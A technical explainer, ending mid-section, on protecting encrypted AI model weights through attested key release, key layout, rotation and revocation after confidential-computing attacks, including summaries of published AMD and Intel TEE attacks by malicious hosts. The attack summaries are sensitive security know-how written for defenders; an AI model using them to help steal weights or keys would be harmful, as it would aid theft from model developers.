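# Rotating and revoking the encryption keys of AI model weights after a platform compromise

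## How encrypted weights and attested key release work, and what a platform compromise breaks

Model weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware, without the developer's permission or safeguards, so developers who want to keep a model closed store its weights encrypted. Under attested key release, the decryption key goes only to servers that can prove, with a signature from their own processor, that they run approved software on approved hardware. That proof depends on protections that chip makers build into processors, and researchers have broken some of them. After such a break, the developer has to decide whether to stop releasing keys, which earlier key releases look suspect, and whether to re-encrypt the weights.

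### Why developers encrypt weights

A model cannot practically run on encrypted weights. Methods for computing on data without decrypting it exist, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes them as too immature for the scale of AI inference (running a trained model to answer requests). The weights must therefore be decrypted somewhere, and encryption confines the plaintext to a few guarded places while storage buckets hold and network links carry only ciphertext. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes an encrypted file format that extends Safetensors, a common format for weight files. Its keys come from a remote key service, so someone who copies the whole file still cannot load the model.

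Disk encryption alone doesn't protect the weights once a server decrypts them, because whoever administers the server can then read them from its memory. If the server is rented, that administrator works for another company. In a 2024 report summarised in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research institute RAND counted 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defined five security levels. For the top two levels, which should withstand state-backed hackers, RAND strongly recommends hardware that prevents administrators from reading the decrypted weights. Developers do not claim to have reached that standard. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed protection against most non-state attackers but placed sophisticated insiders and state programmes that target the company out of scope.

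### Trusted execution environments, attestation and security versions

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the server's operator is not supposed to be able to read. A virtual machine that runs inside a TEE is called a confidential VM. AMD's technology for this is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that on an AMD server, a small security processor on the chip generates a separate memory key for each confidential VM, and the chip encrypts the VM's private memory with that key before the data leaves the package. The hypervisor, the host software that starts and schedules virtual machines, never holds the key.

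AMD's design still requires trusting AMD, the security processor's firmware, and the company that houses the machine. SEV-SNP is not designed to stop physical attacks on a running server, such as tapping the memory bus, and some information still leaks through timing and shared caches.

Attestation lets a developer check that a remote server is using a TEE. It is a signed statement by the hardware of which code and firmware versions are running. While the AMD security processor loads a confidential VM, it adds each page of the initial memory to a running hash. The final hash, called the measurement, changes if any byte or the order of the pages changes. The security processor then signs a report of about one kilobyte that contains the measurement, the firmware versions and settings such as whether debugging is on. It signs with a secret attestation key. AMD certifies the matching public key,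 so anyone can check a report against AMD's root certificate.

The attestation check confirms which code was loaded, but not whether that code is secure. Approved code with a bug still has a matching measurement, and a report from launch can't show a break-in that happens later.

Firmware versions matter because old firmware can have known vulnerabilities. The firmware, microcode and hardware that a TEE's protection depends on form its trusted computing base (TCB). Each updatable part has a security version, a number that the maker raises when it fixes a vulnerability. AMD's Milan and Genoa server chips report security versions for four parts: the security processor's bootloader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the CPU's microcode. Newer chips add a fifth. A developer sets the minimum security version that its release policy accepts. AMD makes this minimum harder to bypass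 by deriving the attestation key from both the chip's built-in secrets and the firmware versions, so a key stolen from outdated firmware should not yield the key for a patched version.

### One key release, step by step

A symmetric key, called the data key, encrypts the weight file. A master key stays in a key management service (the key service, for short) and encrypts, or "wraps", data keys. A wrapped data key can sit in ordinary storage beside the weight file because it cannot be decrypted without the master key.

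Before any server starts, the developer builds and signs the VM image, encrypts the weights, and gives the key service a policy that specifies the expected measurement, the minimum security versions and the required settings. The sequence below follows NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*. The AMD details come from Asad and colleagues, and the handling of the data key comes from Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

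1. The server's operator boots the machine, puts its GPUs into confidential mode and starts a confidential VM from the developer's image. The security processor measures the image as it loads.
2. Software inside the VM opens an encrypted connection to the key service. The verifier, the part of the service that checks attestations, replies with a nonce, a random number for one use only.
3. The VM generates a temporary key pair and requests an attestation report. Into the report's 64-byte free field it puts a hash that covers the nonce and the temporary public key.
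4. The security processor signs the report with the attestation key. The VM sends the report to the key service, together with evidence from the GPUs and the wrapped data key.
5. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates up to AMD's root and consults AMD's list of revoked certificates. It then compares the report with the policy: measurement, debugging off, security versions at or above the minimum, correct nonce. An attacker who recorded an old report cannot replay it, because the nonce would be wrong.
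6. If everything matches, the key service unwraps the data key with the master key, encrypts it to the VM's temporary public key and sends it back.
7. The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPUs.

The last step, sending the weights to the accelerator, depends on the hardware. If the GPU supports confidential computing, as NVIDIA's H100 does, the VM can encrypt the weights again for the transfer, so plaintext exists only in the protected memory of the VM and the GPU. For accelerators without this feature, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a small trusted loader that decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator, while Anthropic relies on its compute providers for physical security and the hypervisor. Anthropic presented this as early research, so it is weak evidence of what any developer runs today.

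The key service controls step 6 but nothing after it. Once the VM has the data key, the service can refuse later requests but cannot take the key back.

### The running example

This example uses invented figures, which later sections also use. A developer has a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, so the weight file is 1 terabyte (TB). The developer keeps an encrypted copy in each of three regions. The key service has released the file's data key to 400 servers, 100 of which are AMD machines that the developer rents from an outside provider.

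The example's model size is realistic, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. The example includes 100 rented machines because they stand in somebody else's building, where the developer has to trust the host to behave well. Owning the building does not remove the problem, though. In October 2026, Anthropic added datacenter physical security and platform security to the goals in its public safety roadmap, citing its own growing datacenter construction as a reason.

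### What a platform compromise exposes

A TEE is supposed to guarantee that outsiders cannot read its memory and that nobody can forge its attestations. An attack may defeat one guarantee and leave the other intact. Four secrets are at stake, and the attacker gains something different from each:

- With the plaintext weights, the attacker can run, alter and pass on the model indefinitely, whatever the developer later does with its keys.
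- With the data key, the attacker can decrypt any copy of the weight file under that key, including a copy stolen long before.
- With the master key, the attacker can unwrap every data key that the developer has wrapped under it, and so may open many models at once.
- With the attestation key, the attacker can forge reports and have the key service send data keys to a machine that runs no approved code and may have no TEE at all.

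The plaintext weights and the data key sit in the memory of the same server, but the key is easier to steal unnoticed. Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave its sensitive environments, which makes the theft of a multi-terabyte file slow and easier to notice. In the running example, the plaintext is a trillion bytes, while a 256-bit data key is 32 bytes, too small for a bandwidth limit to catch. The thief then needs the ciphertext from any one of the three regions, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic tell designers to assume that attackers control the storage buckets. They also warn of attackers who take encrypted weights now and keep them until they find a way to decrypt them, and a leaked data key would give them one.

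The master key normally never reaches the servers that run the model, so a flaw in their TEEs does not by itself expose it. This protection depends on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare a cloud provider's own key service, a custom one on the developer's machines, and a custom one inside the same TEE as the model. RAND's top two security levels in effect require the last option because it keeps the key in protected memory, but a flaw in that type of TEE can then expose the master key along with everything else. With the cloud provider's service, an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the access policy and have the service unwrap data keys without ever seeing the master key.

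An attacker can steal an attestation key without access to any of the 400 servers. If the release policy accepts every genuine AMD chip at the right security version, a key extracted from one chip bought elsewhere could be enough to obtain the key that decrypts the weights, provided that the attacker can also reach the key service and pass any identity check it makes. Theft of the chip secret from which the attestation keys derive is more serious. Asad and colleagues report that researchers obtained this secret from AMD's Milan chips using only software, and could then forge reports for any firmware version. Raising the minimum security version would not by itself stop an attacker who can do this.

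### Four operations with similar names

"Rotation" is ambiguous because it can mean replacing either the master key or the data key. Four terms describe a developer's options more precisely. The options differ most in their effect on an attacker who already has the data key.

| Operation | What it involves | Effect on an attacker who holds the data key |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrapping | The key service decrypts the data key and encrypts it under a new master key; the weight file does not change | None |
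| Re-encryption | A trusted machine decrypts the weight file and encrypts it under a new data key | The old key fails on the new file but still opens every old copy |
| Revocation | The key service refuses further releases of a key, or refuses a class of machines | None, since the attacker needs no further release |
| Destruction | The owner erases a key permanently | None, if the attacker has kept a copy |

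Rewrapping is tempting because it changes only a few dozen bytes of key, while re-encryption in the running example means reading and rewriting 1 TB, then replacing the copies in all three regions. AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys*, the guide to Amazon's key service, warns that rotating a master key neither replaces the data keys nor re-encrypts any data, and that it "will not mitigate the effect of a compromised data key". Amazon's automatic rotation does not rewrap data keys either. The service keeps all earlier versions of the master key and uses them to decrypt whatever they encrypted, which is why AWS advises against rotation unless a regulation or contract requires it. That advice is sound for a master key that never leaves the service, but it doesn't mean data keys are safe, because they leave the service at every release.

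Rotation and revocation are easy to confuse, as an OpenAI help page shows. The page covers keys that customers control to protect their own stored data, such as conversations, not model weights. Rotating such a key leaves OpenAI's access to old data unchanged, whereas revoking it cuts off that access. According to the page, some customers point an alias at a different key thinking they are rotating the key, when they are actually revoking it. Revocation can take up to an hour because OpenAI's systems keep cached entries until they expire. A thief who has copied a data key can keep using it after revocation.

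A developer can reverse the revocation of a key but not its destruction. If the only wrapped copy of a data key depends on a master key, destroying that master key makes the weight file unreadable even to its owner. After rewrapping the data key under a new master key, the developer may still eventually need to destroy the old one, because it can unwrap any old copy left in a forgotten backup.

Now suppose an attacker could read the memory of the 100 rented machines. Only re-encryption produces a weight file that the leaked data key cannot open. It helps only if revocation comes first, because otherwise the key service would release the new data key to the same 100 machines.

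## Laying out data keys and master keys so that they can be replaced

Before any attack, the developer decides how to split the weight file, how many data keys to use, and who may read each copy. These choices affect how much work it takes to replace a key. Envelope encryption means encrypting data under a data key, and the data key under a master key. A small file needs little more than this. A 1 TB weight file must also be split into pieces, because AES-GCM, the usual cipher, can encrypt only a limited amount of data in a single operation.

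### The size limit on one AES-GCM message

AES-GCM is an authenticated cipher, which means it hides data and detects changes to it. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007) specifies it for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each encryption takes a key, a plaintext, a nonce that must never repeat under the same key, and optional associated data, such as a file name, which stays readable but cannot be changed unnoticed. It produces a ciphertext as long as the plaintext and a tag of up to 16 bytes. Decryption recomputes the tag and returns an error instead of plaintext if the ciphertext, nonce, associated data or tag has changed.

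AES-GCM encrypts a counter and combines the result with the plaintext, 16 bytes at a time. The counter has 32 bits, and if it wrapped around, the cipher would reuse encrypted counter values. Dworkin therefore limits one message to 2³⁹ − 256 bits, 32 bytes short of 64 GiB, so the running example's file of 10¹² bytes needs at least 15 messages.

Most developers would choose much smaller pieces, or chunks, for practical reasons. A server should not use any plaintext before it has checked the tag, so with messages of the maximum size it would have to hold 64 GiB back at a time, and one damaged byte would mean fetching all 64 GiB again. Small chunks cost some storage, since each needs a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag:

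| Chunk size | Chunks in 1 TB | Nonces and tags |
|---|---|---|
| 64 GiB less 32 bytes (the maximum) | 15 | 420 bytes |
| 1 GiB | 932 | 26 kB |
| 64 MiB | 14,902 | 417 kB |
| 1 MiB | 953,675 | 26.7 MB |

Smaller chunks also make forgery slightly harder. According to Dworkin, an attacker's chance of forging a ciphertext grows in proportion to its length and is roughly n/2ᵗ for n 16-byte blocks and a t-bit tag. With a 128-bit tag, the chance is about 2⁻⁹⁶ for a message of the maximum size and 2⁻¹⁰⁶ for a 64 MiB chunk. Both are negligible, so forgery risk shouldn't determine the chunk size. The difference would matter with a 32-bit tag, which the 2007 standard still allows for special uses.

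*CryptoTensors* encrypts each tensor (one weight matrix) as a separate message, which lets a loader fetch and decrypt a single tensor. The format stores nonces and tags in the file's header, so each encrypted tensor stays at its original position and existing software can still find it. A tensor larger than 64 GiB would have to be split.

### Keeping nonces unique

If AES-GCM uses a nonce twice under the same key, an attacker who holds both ciphertexts can cancel out the encryption and learn how the two plaintexts differ. Dworkin adds that the attacker can probably also recover the internal key that protects the tags, and then alter files without detection. That would let someone with write access to storage change the model weights that servers load.

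One of the two approved ways to avoid repeating a nonce is to draw each one at random. A key may then perform at most 2³² encryptions, which keeps the chance of any repeat below 2⁻³². NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) describes this limit as a significant problem for systems that encrypt huge numbers of messages, but it hardly affects weight files. At 14,902 chunks per pass, one data key could encrypt the whole 1 TB file about 288,000 times before reaching the limit.

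The other way to choose nonces is with a counter. Dworkin suggests 32 bits that identify the device and 64 bits that count its messages, and a chunk's number in the file can serve as the count. But if an encryption job crashes halfway and restarts under the same key after the developer has updated the weights, the chunks it had already encrypted get the same nonces as before with different contents. Generating a new data key for every pass over the file removes this risk. It also fits AWS's advice to use a data key once, or just a few times.

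The 2007 text is still the current standard. NIST announced in 2024 that it would revise the text, but its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), published on 1 June, did not include a draft. The comment period closed on 31 July. NIST plans to remove tags shorter than 96 bits. It also proposes a wider variant that works on 256-bit blocks with 192-bit nonces, and asks whether 2⁶⁴ encryptions per key would be enough for it. The revision probably won't require a developer who uses 96-bit nonces and 128-bit tags today to re-encrypt anything.

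### What the manifest has to bind

The nonces, the tags and the wrapped data key need a home, usually a small signed file called a manifest. Encrypting the weights then goes like this:

1. A trusted machine generates a random 256-bit data key.
2. It splits the weight file into 64 MiB chunks and encrypts each with its own nonce. The associated data for each chunk contains the model's name, the file version and the chunk's number.
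3. The key service wraps the data key under the master key.
4. The machine writes the manifest and signs it with the developer's signing key.
5. It uploads the chunks and the manifest, then erases the data key from its memory.

A server that loads the model checks the manifest's signature against a public key in the approved VM image. It obtains the data key through attested release and decrypts the chunks, supplying the expected name, version and number for each as associated data. If storage returns chunk 7 of version 1 when the server expects chunk 7 of version 2, decryption fails. An old chunk would fail even without the associated data if each version had its own data key, but the associated data matters when two versions share a key, for instance because the developer changed part of the model and re-encrypted only the changed chunks.

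The manifest needs at least these fields:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Model name and file version | Keeps out chunks from other models and older versions |
| Number of chunks, with a nonce and tag for each | Reveals missing or reordered chunks |
| Data key identifier and a commitment to the data key | Stops anyone from substituting a different data key |
| Wrapped data key, with the master key's identifier and version | Tells the key service what to unwrap, and with which version |
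| Cipher and tag length | Allows later files to use a different cipher |

The commitment is a value, such as a cryptographic hash of the data key, that only one key matches. It is needed because AES-GCM doesn't guarantee that a ciphertext decrypts under only one key. Someone who can choose the keys can build a ciphertext that decrypts to a different valid plaintext under each of two keys. AWS's *Key Commitment Issues in S3 Encryption Clients* (2025) reported this weakness in libraries for six programming languages. The libraries could store the wrapped data key in a separate file that nothing tied to the ciphertext. According to OSV's *GHSA-x44p-gvrj-pj2r* (2025), an attacker needed a rogue key that decrypted the object to something the attacker wanted, and permission to overwrite the separate file. The weakness threatened integrity but did not reveal any data.

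AWS's fix binds the wrapped key to the ciphertext. AWS released it in two stages, first a minor version that could only read the new format, then a major version that could also write it. Anyone who adds a field to a weight manifest can follow the same order, updating every server that reads the format before any machine writes it.

A valid signature proves that the developer made a manifest, but not that the manifest is the latest. An attacker who controls a storage bucket can restore the old manifest and chunks, and every check will pass. The servers therefore have to check which version is current using a source the attacker can't write to. The key service is a natural place for this, since it can withhold a data key that the developer has retired.

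*CryptoTensors* puts the release policy in the file's header, under the same signature as the rest of the header, and the key service checks that signature before it applies the policy. This makes the file self-contained, but if the developer later raises the minimum security version, every old copy of the file still carries the old policy with a valid signature. The key service therefore needs its own minimum security version, which applies regardless of what the file permits.

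Replacing a data key also changes records outside the file. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* notes that replacing a model's key changes the file's digest, the key identifier or the release policy. It says the operator should register the new metadata, update the key policy and then retire the old key, all under the control of the company that owns the model.

### How much one data key should cover

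The simplest layout uses one data key for the whole model, with the same ciphertext in every region. Using more keys can reduce how much of the model a single leaked key decrypts. To compare the options, suppose that the model in the running example is split into 20 separate files (shards) of 50 GB each, that the 100 rented machines are all in one region, and that a layout with keys per provider gives those machines their own copy of the model.

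| One data key per | What one leaked key opens | Keys and stored copies | Work to replace one leaked key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Every copy in every region | 1 key, 3 copies (3 TB) | Encrypt 1 TB, replace 3 copies |
| Shard | 5% of the weights, in every region | 20 keys, 3 copies (3 TB) | Encrypt 50 GB, replace 3 copies of one shard |
| Region | The whole model, from one region's copy | 3 keys, 3 copies (3 TB) | Encrypt 1 TB, replace 1 copy |
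| Provider | The whole model, from that provider's copies | 2 keys, 4 copies (4 TB) | For the rented machines: encrypt 1 TB, replace 1 copy |
| Release period of three months | The whole model, from copies made in that period | 4 new keys a year, 3 current copies (3 TB) | For the current key: encrypt 1 TB, replace 3 copies |

Wrapped keys take up almost no storage. A 256-bit key wrapped with AES-GCM takes 60 bytes: 32 for the key, 12 for the nonce and 16 for the tag. Separate data keys for each customer require much more storage, because the same weights encrypted under different keys become different ciphertexts and the customers can no longer share a file. A developer with 50 customers would have to store 50 copies of the weights, or 50 TB.

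Separate keys for each shard help only if no single server holds the whole model. In the running example, each server loads the complete file, so an attacker who can read one server's memory finds all 20 keys. If the developer spreads the model over several machines, the key service can give each machine only the keys for its own shards. *CryptoTensors* gives every tensor its own data key, but this also provides no extra protection when one server loads every tensor.

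Separate keys for each region or provider still encrypt the same weights, so anyone who decrypts one copy has the model. The separation can make it harder to find the ciphertext that a stolen key decrypts. Suppose a thief takes the data key for the rented machines from one machine's memory. If the whole model used one key, that key would decrypt any copy from any region, including one stolen a year earlier. With separate keys, it decrypts only the rented machines' copy. This hinders the thief if only the rented machines can read the bucket that holds that copy. If every server can read every bucket, the thief can download the copy from whichever bucket holds it, and the separate keys achieve nothing.

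Even strict access rules don't stop the hosting company's employees from copying the encrypted file, because it crosses the company's network every time a rented machine loads the model. A dishonest employee could record it there and would then need only the key. The rules for releasing keys also have to match the storage rules. If the key service would give the in-house machines' key to a rented AMD server, an attacker who controls that server could request it.

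Separate keys per provider still seem worth 1 TB of extra storage in this example. If a flaw affects only the rented machines, and their attestations can't unlock the in-house key, the developer has to examine 100 key releases instead of 400 and replace one copy instead of three.

In a similar-looking arrangement that takes less storage, several master keys, one for each provider, wrap the same data key. Every provider's servers then hold that data key in memory, so a leak at one of them opens every copy of the weights, as with a single key per model. Some developers may still be tempted by this arrangement because each provider adds only another 60 bytes, and the developer can cut one off by disabling its master key.

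Changing the data key every three months limits the number of servers that receive each key, which leaves fewer key releases to examine after an attack. It doesn't protect the weights from someone who has both an old key and a copy of the file from the same period, since last quarter's weights are as useful as this quarter's. It also requires regular re-encryption even when nothing has gone wrong. In the example, that means encrypting 4 TB and writing 12 TB of copies each year. A later section covers methods that reduce this work.

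### What automatic rotation does in the large key services

The three big cloud providers all offer automatic master key rotation, which leaves the stored data unchanged. They differ in how they handle old versions of the master key.

| | Amazon (AWS KMS) | Google (Cloud KMS) | Microsoft (Azure Key Vault) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encrypts stored data | No | No | No |
| Old wrapped data keys | Still open; the service picks the right version | Still open while the old version is active | Still open while the old version is enabled |
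| Retiring one old version | Not possible for keys that AWS generates | Possible | Possible |
| Interval | 365 days by default | Regular schedule; 90 days given as an example | At least every two years |

On AWS, the person who unwraps a data key can't choose which version of the master key the service uses, and AWS deletes the old versions it generated only when the customer deletes the whole master key. Customers can import their own key material and delete a single version of it, but the entire master key then stops working. Rotating the master key after a security incident therefore won't stop old wrapped copies of a data key from working. The developer has to create a separate master key, rewrap the data keys under it, and disable the old one.

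Google Cloud's *Key rotation* explains that old key versions stay active, and customers keep paying for them, until somebody destroys them. According to Google Cloud's *CMEK key rotation*, some products rewrap existing data keys after a rotation, some use the new version only for new data, and others ignore the new version altogether. Cloud Storage, the file store a developer would most likely use for weights, never rewraps the data key of an existing object. A weight file uploaded two years ago therefore remains under the master key version of that time, however often the key has rotated since.

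Microsoft's *Configure cryptographic key auto-rotation in Azure Key Vault* says that rotation rewraps data keys, and that both the old and new versions of the master key must stay enabled until the rewrapping is complete. Microsoft warns that its services take between one hour and 24 hours or more to detect a new version. It recommends that software record the exact master key version with the data so that it can find the right one for unwrapping. Software that always uses the newest version would fail to open old files.

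None of these services can see the data keys in a manifest that a developer designed, so if the developer's own software wraps the weight file's key, that software also has to rewrap it.

The providers disagree about whether regular rotation is worth doing. AWS sees little security benefit, because a master key encrypts so few things that nobody could break it through overuse. Google recommends it, partly because it limits how much data a leaked key version can decrypt and partly because it tests the procedure before an emergency. For weights, testing the procedure is the better reason to rotate. A master key that wraps a few hundred data keys is nowhere near any limit on use, but a developer who has never rotated one may discover during an incident that some loader can't read the new manifest.

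### What rewrapping costs

Rewrapping the data key for one model takes one request to unwrap the 60-byte wrapped key, another to wrap the data key again, a new signature, and a replaced manifest in each of three regions. Even 1,000 wrapped keys take up only 60 kB. In a format such as *CryptoTensors*, where the signed header includes the wrapped keys, every rewrapping requires the signing key as well as the master key. A developer can avoid this by keeping the wrapped key in a separate record that the manifest identifies by its commitment, so that the signed part doesn't change.

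Systems with many keys sometimes add a layer of intermediate keys between the master key and the keys for individual files. *Manual Key Rotation*, from the documentation for the MarkLogic database, describes this design. When the master key changes, the database re-encrypts only the intermediate keys. Old backups stay under the old keys, and MarkLogic warns that administrators may still need expired keys to read them. Weight files raise the same problem, so the slow part of rewrapping is finding every copy of the manifest, including those in backups and test environments, before disabling the old master key.

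Weights can also sit on a cloud disk with its own encryption, where changing the key takes longer. AWS describes copying a snapshot of the disk under the new key, creating a new disk from the copy, attaching it to a new server and retiring the old one.

When misuse is suspected, Google Cloud's *Re-encrypting data* tells customers to decrypt the data with the old version of the master key, encrypt it with the new version, and then disable or destroy the old one. With envelope encryption, the "data" in these instructions is the data key, because that is what goes through the key service. Following the steps therefore only rewraps the data key, which does not stop a thief who already has it.

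Google's page on rotation says to disable a suspect key version as soon as possible, but re-encryption needs that version to be working. A reasonable solution is to remove permission to use the old version from everyone except the job that rewraps the keys, then disable the version when that job finishes.

### Keeping the master key inside the key service

The cloud services are designed so that nobody can extract the master key. AWS says the key never leaves its service unencrypted, even when the service copies it between regions. Each use of the key must therefore go through the service, which can refuse and record the request.

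Some designs give up this protection. *CryptoTensors* requires authorised users to have the master key, because their software needs it to decrypt the tensor keys. An attacker who reads the memory of one user's machine gets the master key and can decrypt every file whose tensor keys are wrapped under it, even if each file has hundreds of separate tensor keys. A developer who uses a format like this should at least create a separate master key for each model. Alternatively, the key service can unwrap the data keys and send only those.

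If the master key is kept in a service, no server can load the model while the service is down, and the developer has to trust whoever runs it. Copying a key to several regions can also fail to confine a leak to one region. AWS's multi-Region keys, for example, share the same key material, so any region's copy can unwrap what another region's copy has wrapped.

Suppose a developer has wrapped the data keys of 12 models, each 1 TB, under one master key. If an attacker gained permission to use the master key but never obtained the key itself, the key service's log should list each data key that the attacker unwrapped. If the log lists the data keys of two models, and the developer trusts the log, only those two models' files need new data keys.

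If the master key leaked, logs can't show which data keys the attacker unwrapped, because the attacker can unwrap them elsewhere without sending a request. The wrapped keys sit in ordinary storage, so the developer has to assume that the attacker has copies of all 12. Rewrapping them under a new master key doesn't help, because the stolen key still opens the old wrapped copies. The developer has to create a new master key and 12 new data keys, then re-encrypt all 12 files, which means encrypting 12 TB and replacing 36 TB of copies in three regions. With one master key per model, the same leak would mean encrypting 1 TB and replacing 3 TB.

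## Judging whether a published attack calls for revocation

Someone has to judge each published attack on confidential VMs as it appears, often from a news article and a short notice by the chip maker. Researchers published at least ten such attacks between October 2025 and November 2026. If the developer in the running example stopped all key releases after each one, none of its 400 servers could reload the model after a restart, but if it ignored them all, whoever runs the 100 rented machines would have several proven ways to take the data key.

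### Five questions, in order

The developer can answer the first questions from its own records. If the answer to question 1 or 2 rules the attack out, it can leave the others for later.

1. Which hardware does the attack work on? The developer compares the processor generation and memory type with the machines it uses, and with every machine its release policy would accept, which may be a much longer list. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Battering RAM, an attack through the memory modules, affects systems with DDR4 memory. A developer with only newer DDR5 servers can ignore it, provided the key service refuses older chips. Researchers often test a single chip, so it is safer to treat untested relatives of that chip as affected until someone shows otherwise.
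2. What access does the attacker need, and who has it? Some attacks need only a virtual machine on the same server. Others need control of the hypervisor or the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server), or physical contact with the machine.
3. What does the attacker get? Reading a confidential VM's memory exposes the data key on that server. Forging attestation exposes every data key that the policy would release to the forged machine. A flaw that only lets the attacker change memory sounds milder, but it can lead to the theft of keys.
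4. Does attestation show whether a machine has the fix? The key service can tell patched machines from unpatched ones only if the fix raises a security version in the attestation report. A BIOS setting that the host could switch back gives no such proof.
5. Is there a fix, and if not, could there be one? Firmware and microcode updates can repair some flaws. Others lie in circuits that no update can change.

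Question 2 usually decides the matter, because the same access belongs to different people in different buildings:

| Access needed | Who has it in the developer's own data centre | Who has it on a rented machine |
|---|---|---|
| A virtual machine on the same server | Nobody outside, if only the developer's jobs run there | Any customer whom the host places on that server |
| The hypervisor | The developer's administrators, or an intruder who has taken over the host | The hosting company's administrators, or an intruder |
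| The BIOS | Staff who update firmware, or someone who tampered with the server before delivery | The hosting company and its suppliers |
| The hardware itself | Technicians and visitors whom the developer admits | Technicians and contractors whom the developer has never met |

An attack can also move the attacker up this table. Root (2025), in *Virtual-machine escape*, described an attack in which ETH Zurich researchers used an ordinary virtual machine they controlled to steal data that normally only the server's administrator can read. The attack doesn't expose the memory of a confidential VM, which the administrator can't read either. But if the stolen data included an administrator's password, the attacker might gain control of the hypervisor, which is enough for several of the attacks below.

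### Attacks by a malicious host that firmware can fix

Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior, all from ETH Zurich, exploit Infinity Fabric, the network inside an AMD processor that links its cores, memory and security processor. A malicious host misconfigures this network so that the security processor works with wrong data. The host can then switch a victim's confidential VM into debug mode and read its memory. The policy's check that debugging is off doesn't prevent this, because the host can turn debugging on after the VM has received the data key. With Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior, the host can also run a VM of its own whose attestation report contains the measurement of an approved image.

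SKYFALL, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, only reads data. It recovers parts of a confidential VM's state that remain in the processor's cache.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde), *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde) and *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) each give the conditions for the attack they describe. The success rate for Fabricked comes from Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The details of Mior and SKYFALL come from The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), published on 13 November. Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 are successive generations of AMD processor design.

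| Attack | Hardware tested | Access needed | Result | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Zen 5 | Hypervisor and BIOS | 100% success | Fix released |
| BreakFAST | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Hypervisor | 100% accuracy, in 1 to 25 milliseconds | Acknowledged; two vulnerability numbers assigned |
| Staleus | Zen 4 (EPYC 9124) and Zen 5 (EPYC 9135) | Hypervisor | 100% success | Acknowledged; one vulnerability number assigned |
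| Mior | Zen 5 (EPYC 9135) | Hypervisor, BIOS and a plug-in device such as a graphics card | 1,000 successes in 1,000 attempts | Security-processor firmware dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
| SKYFALL | EPYC server processors | Hypervisor | Register contents and a disk-encryption key recovered from a test VM | Microcode dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

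With success rates like these, a developer can't count on an attacker needing days of failed attempts that somebody would notice. Giersfeld and colleagues add that BreakFAST is hard to detect. A lack of alarms from the rented machines is therefore only weak evidence that nobody attacked them.

Attestation remains useful against this attack once a fix raises a security version. An attacker can forge the measurement in a report, but an unpatched chip still shouldn't be able to sign as a patched one unless the attacker has extracted the chip's built-in secret.

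The fix for one of these attacks gives little protection against the next. *RMPocalypse* (2025) presented an attack on every AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP. It corrupted the reverse map table, the in-memory record of who owns each page. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD had released fixes. Fabricked and Mior later corrupted the same table by different routes. According to The Hacker News, the Mior team considers its flaw unrelated to Fabricked and its fix. A developer who raised the minimum security version after Fabricked would have to raise it again for Mior. Giersfeld and colleagues describe interconnect attacks as a systemic class and recommend design changes as well as stop-gap fixes. Until AMD makes such changes, it seems sensible to expect more of these attacks and to make raising the minimum version routine.

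Mior's requirements are less restrictive than they look. The ETH Zurich team changed the BIOS for its tests, but AMD's security design assumes that the BIOS may be hostile. The attack also needs a plug-in device, but servers that run large models usually contain several accelerator cards. The team tested only one chip. It considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no equipment on which it could change the BIOS for those generations. The attack also worked with ciphertext hiding turned on, an option that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a VM's memory.

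For Mior, AMD lists security processor firmware dated 12 August, but it plans to give server makers the complete platform firmware only in December, and they then have to build their own updates from it. Schlüter and colleagues explain in their work on Fabricked that AMD's signed firmware for the security processor normally ships in the same image as the BIOS, so the hosting company may have to wait for its server maker. The developer needs to ask AMD whether the August firmware is enough and which security version proves that it is installed. Without a clear answer, the developer should treat the rented machines as unfixed.

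SKYFALL only reads data, but it directly threatens the data key. Like a disk-encryption key, the data key for a weight file is a short symmetric key that the processor loads into its registers for decryption. In their test, the researchers changed the VM's kernel so that it paused when the disk-encryption key was in the registers. An attacker couldn't do this to an approved image without changing its measurement, but the team says that a malicious hypervisor could instead step through the VM's execution with an existing technique. It therefore seems safer to treat the data key as exposed on unpatched hosts, although the test did not show that the key could be stolen from an unmodified VM. The researchers' page, *SKYFALL*, also lists decrypted microcode and protected firmware memory among the data they recovered.

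### Physical attacks that no software update can fix

An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. It lets an attacker see all the traffic to that module and, in some designs, interfere with it. Server TEEs encrypt this traffic, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker can recognise repeated values. The processor also can't check freshness, meaning whether the encrypted data it reads back is the latest version.

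*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) exploits the repeated ciphertext. The researchers report building their equipment for less than $1,000 from parts available second-hand, compared with an estimate of around $170,000 in earlier work. They tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon Scalable processors and AMD's Zen 5. The attacker must attach the interposer and control the server's operating system.

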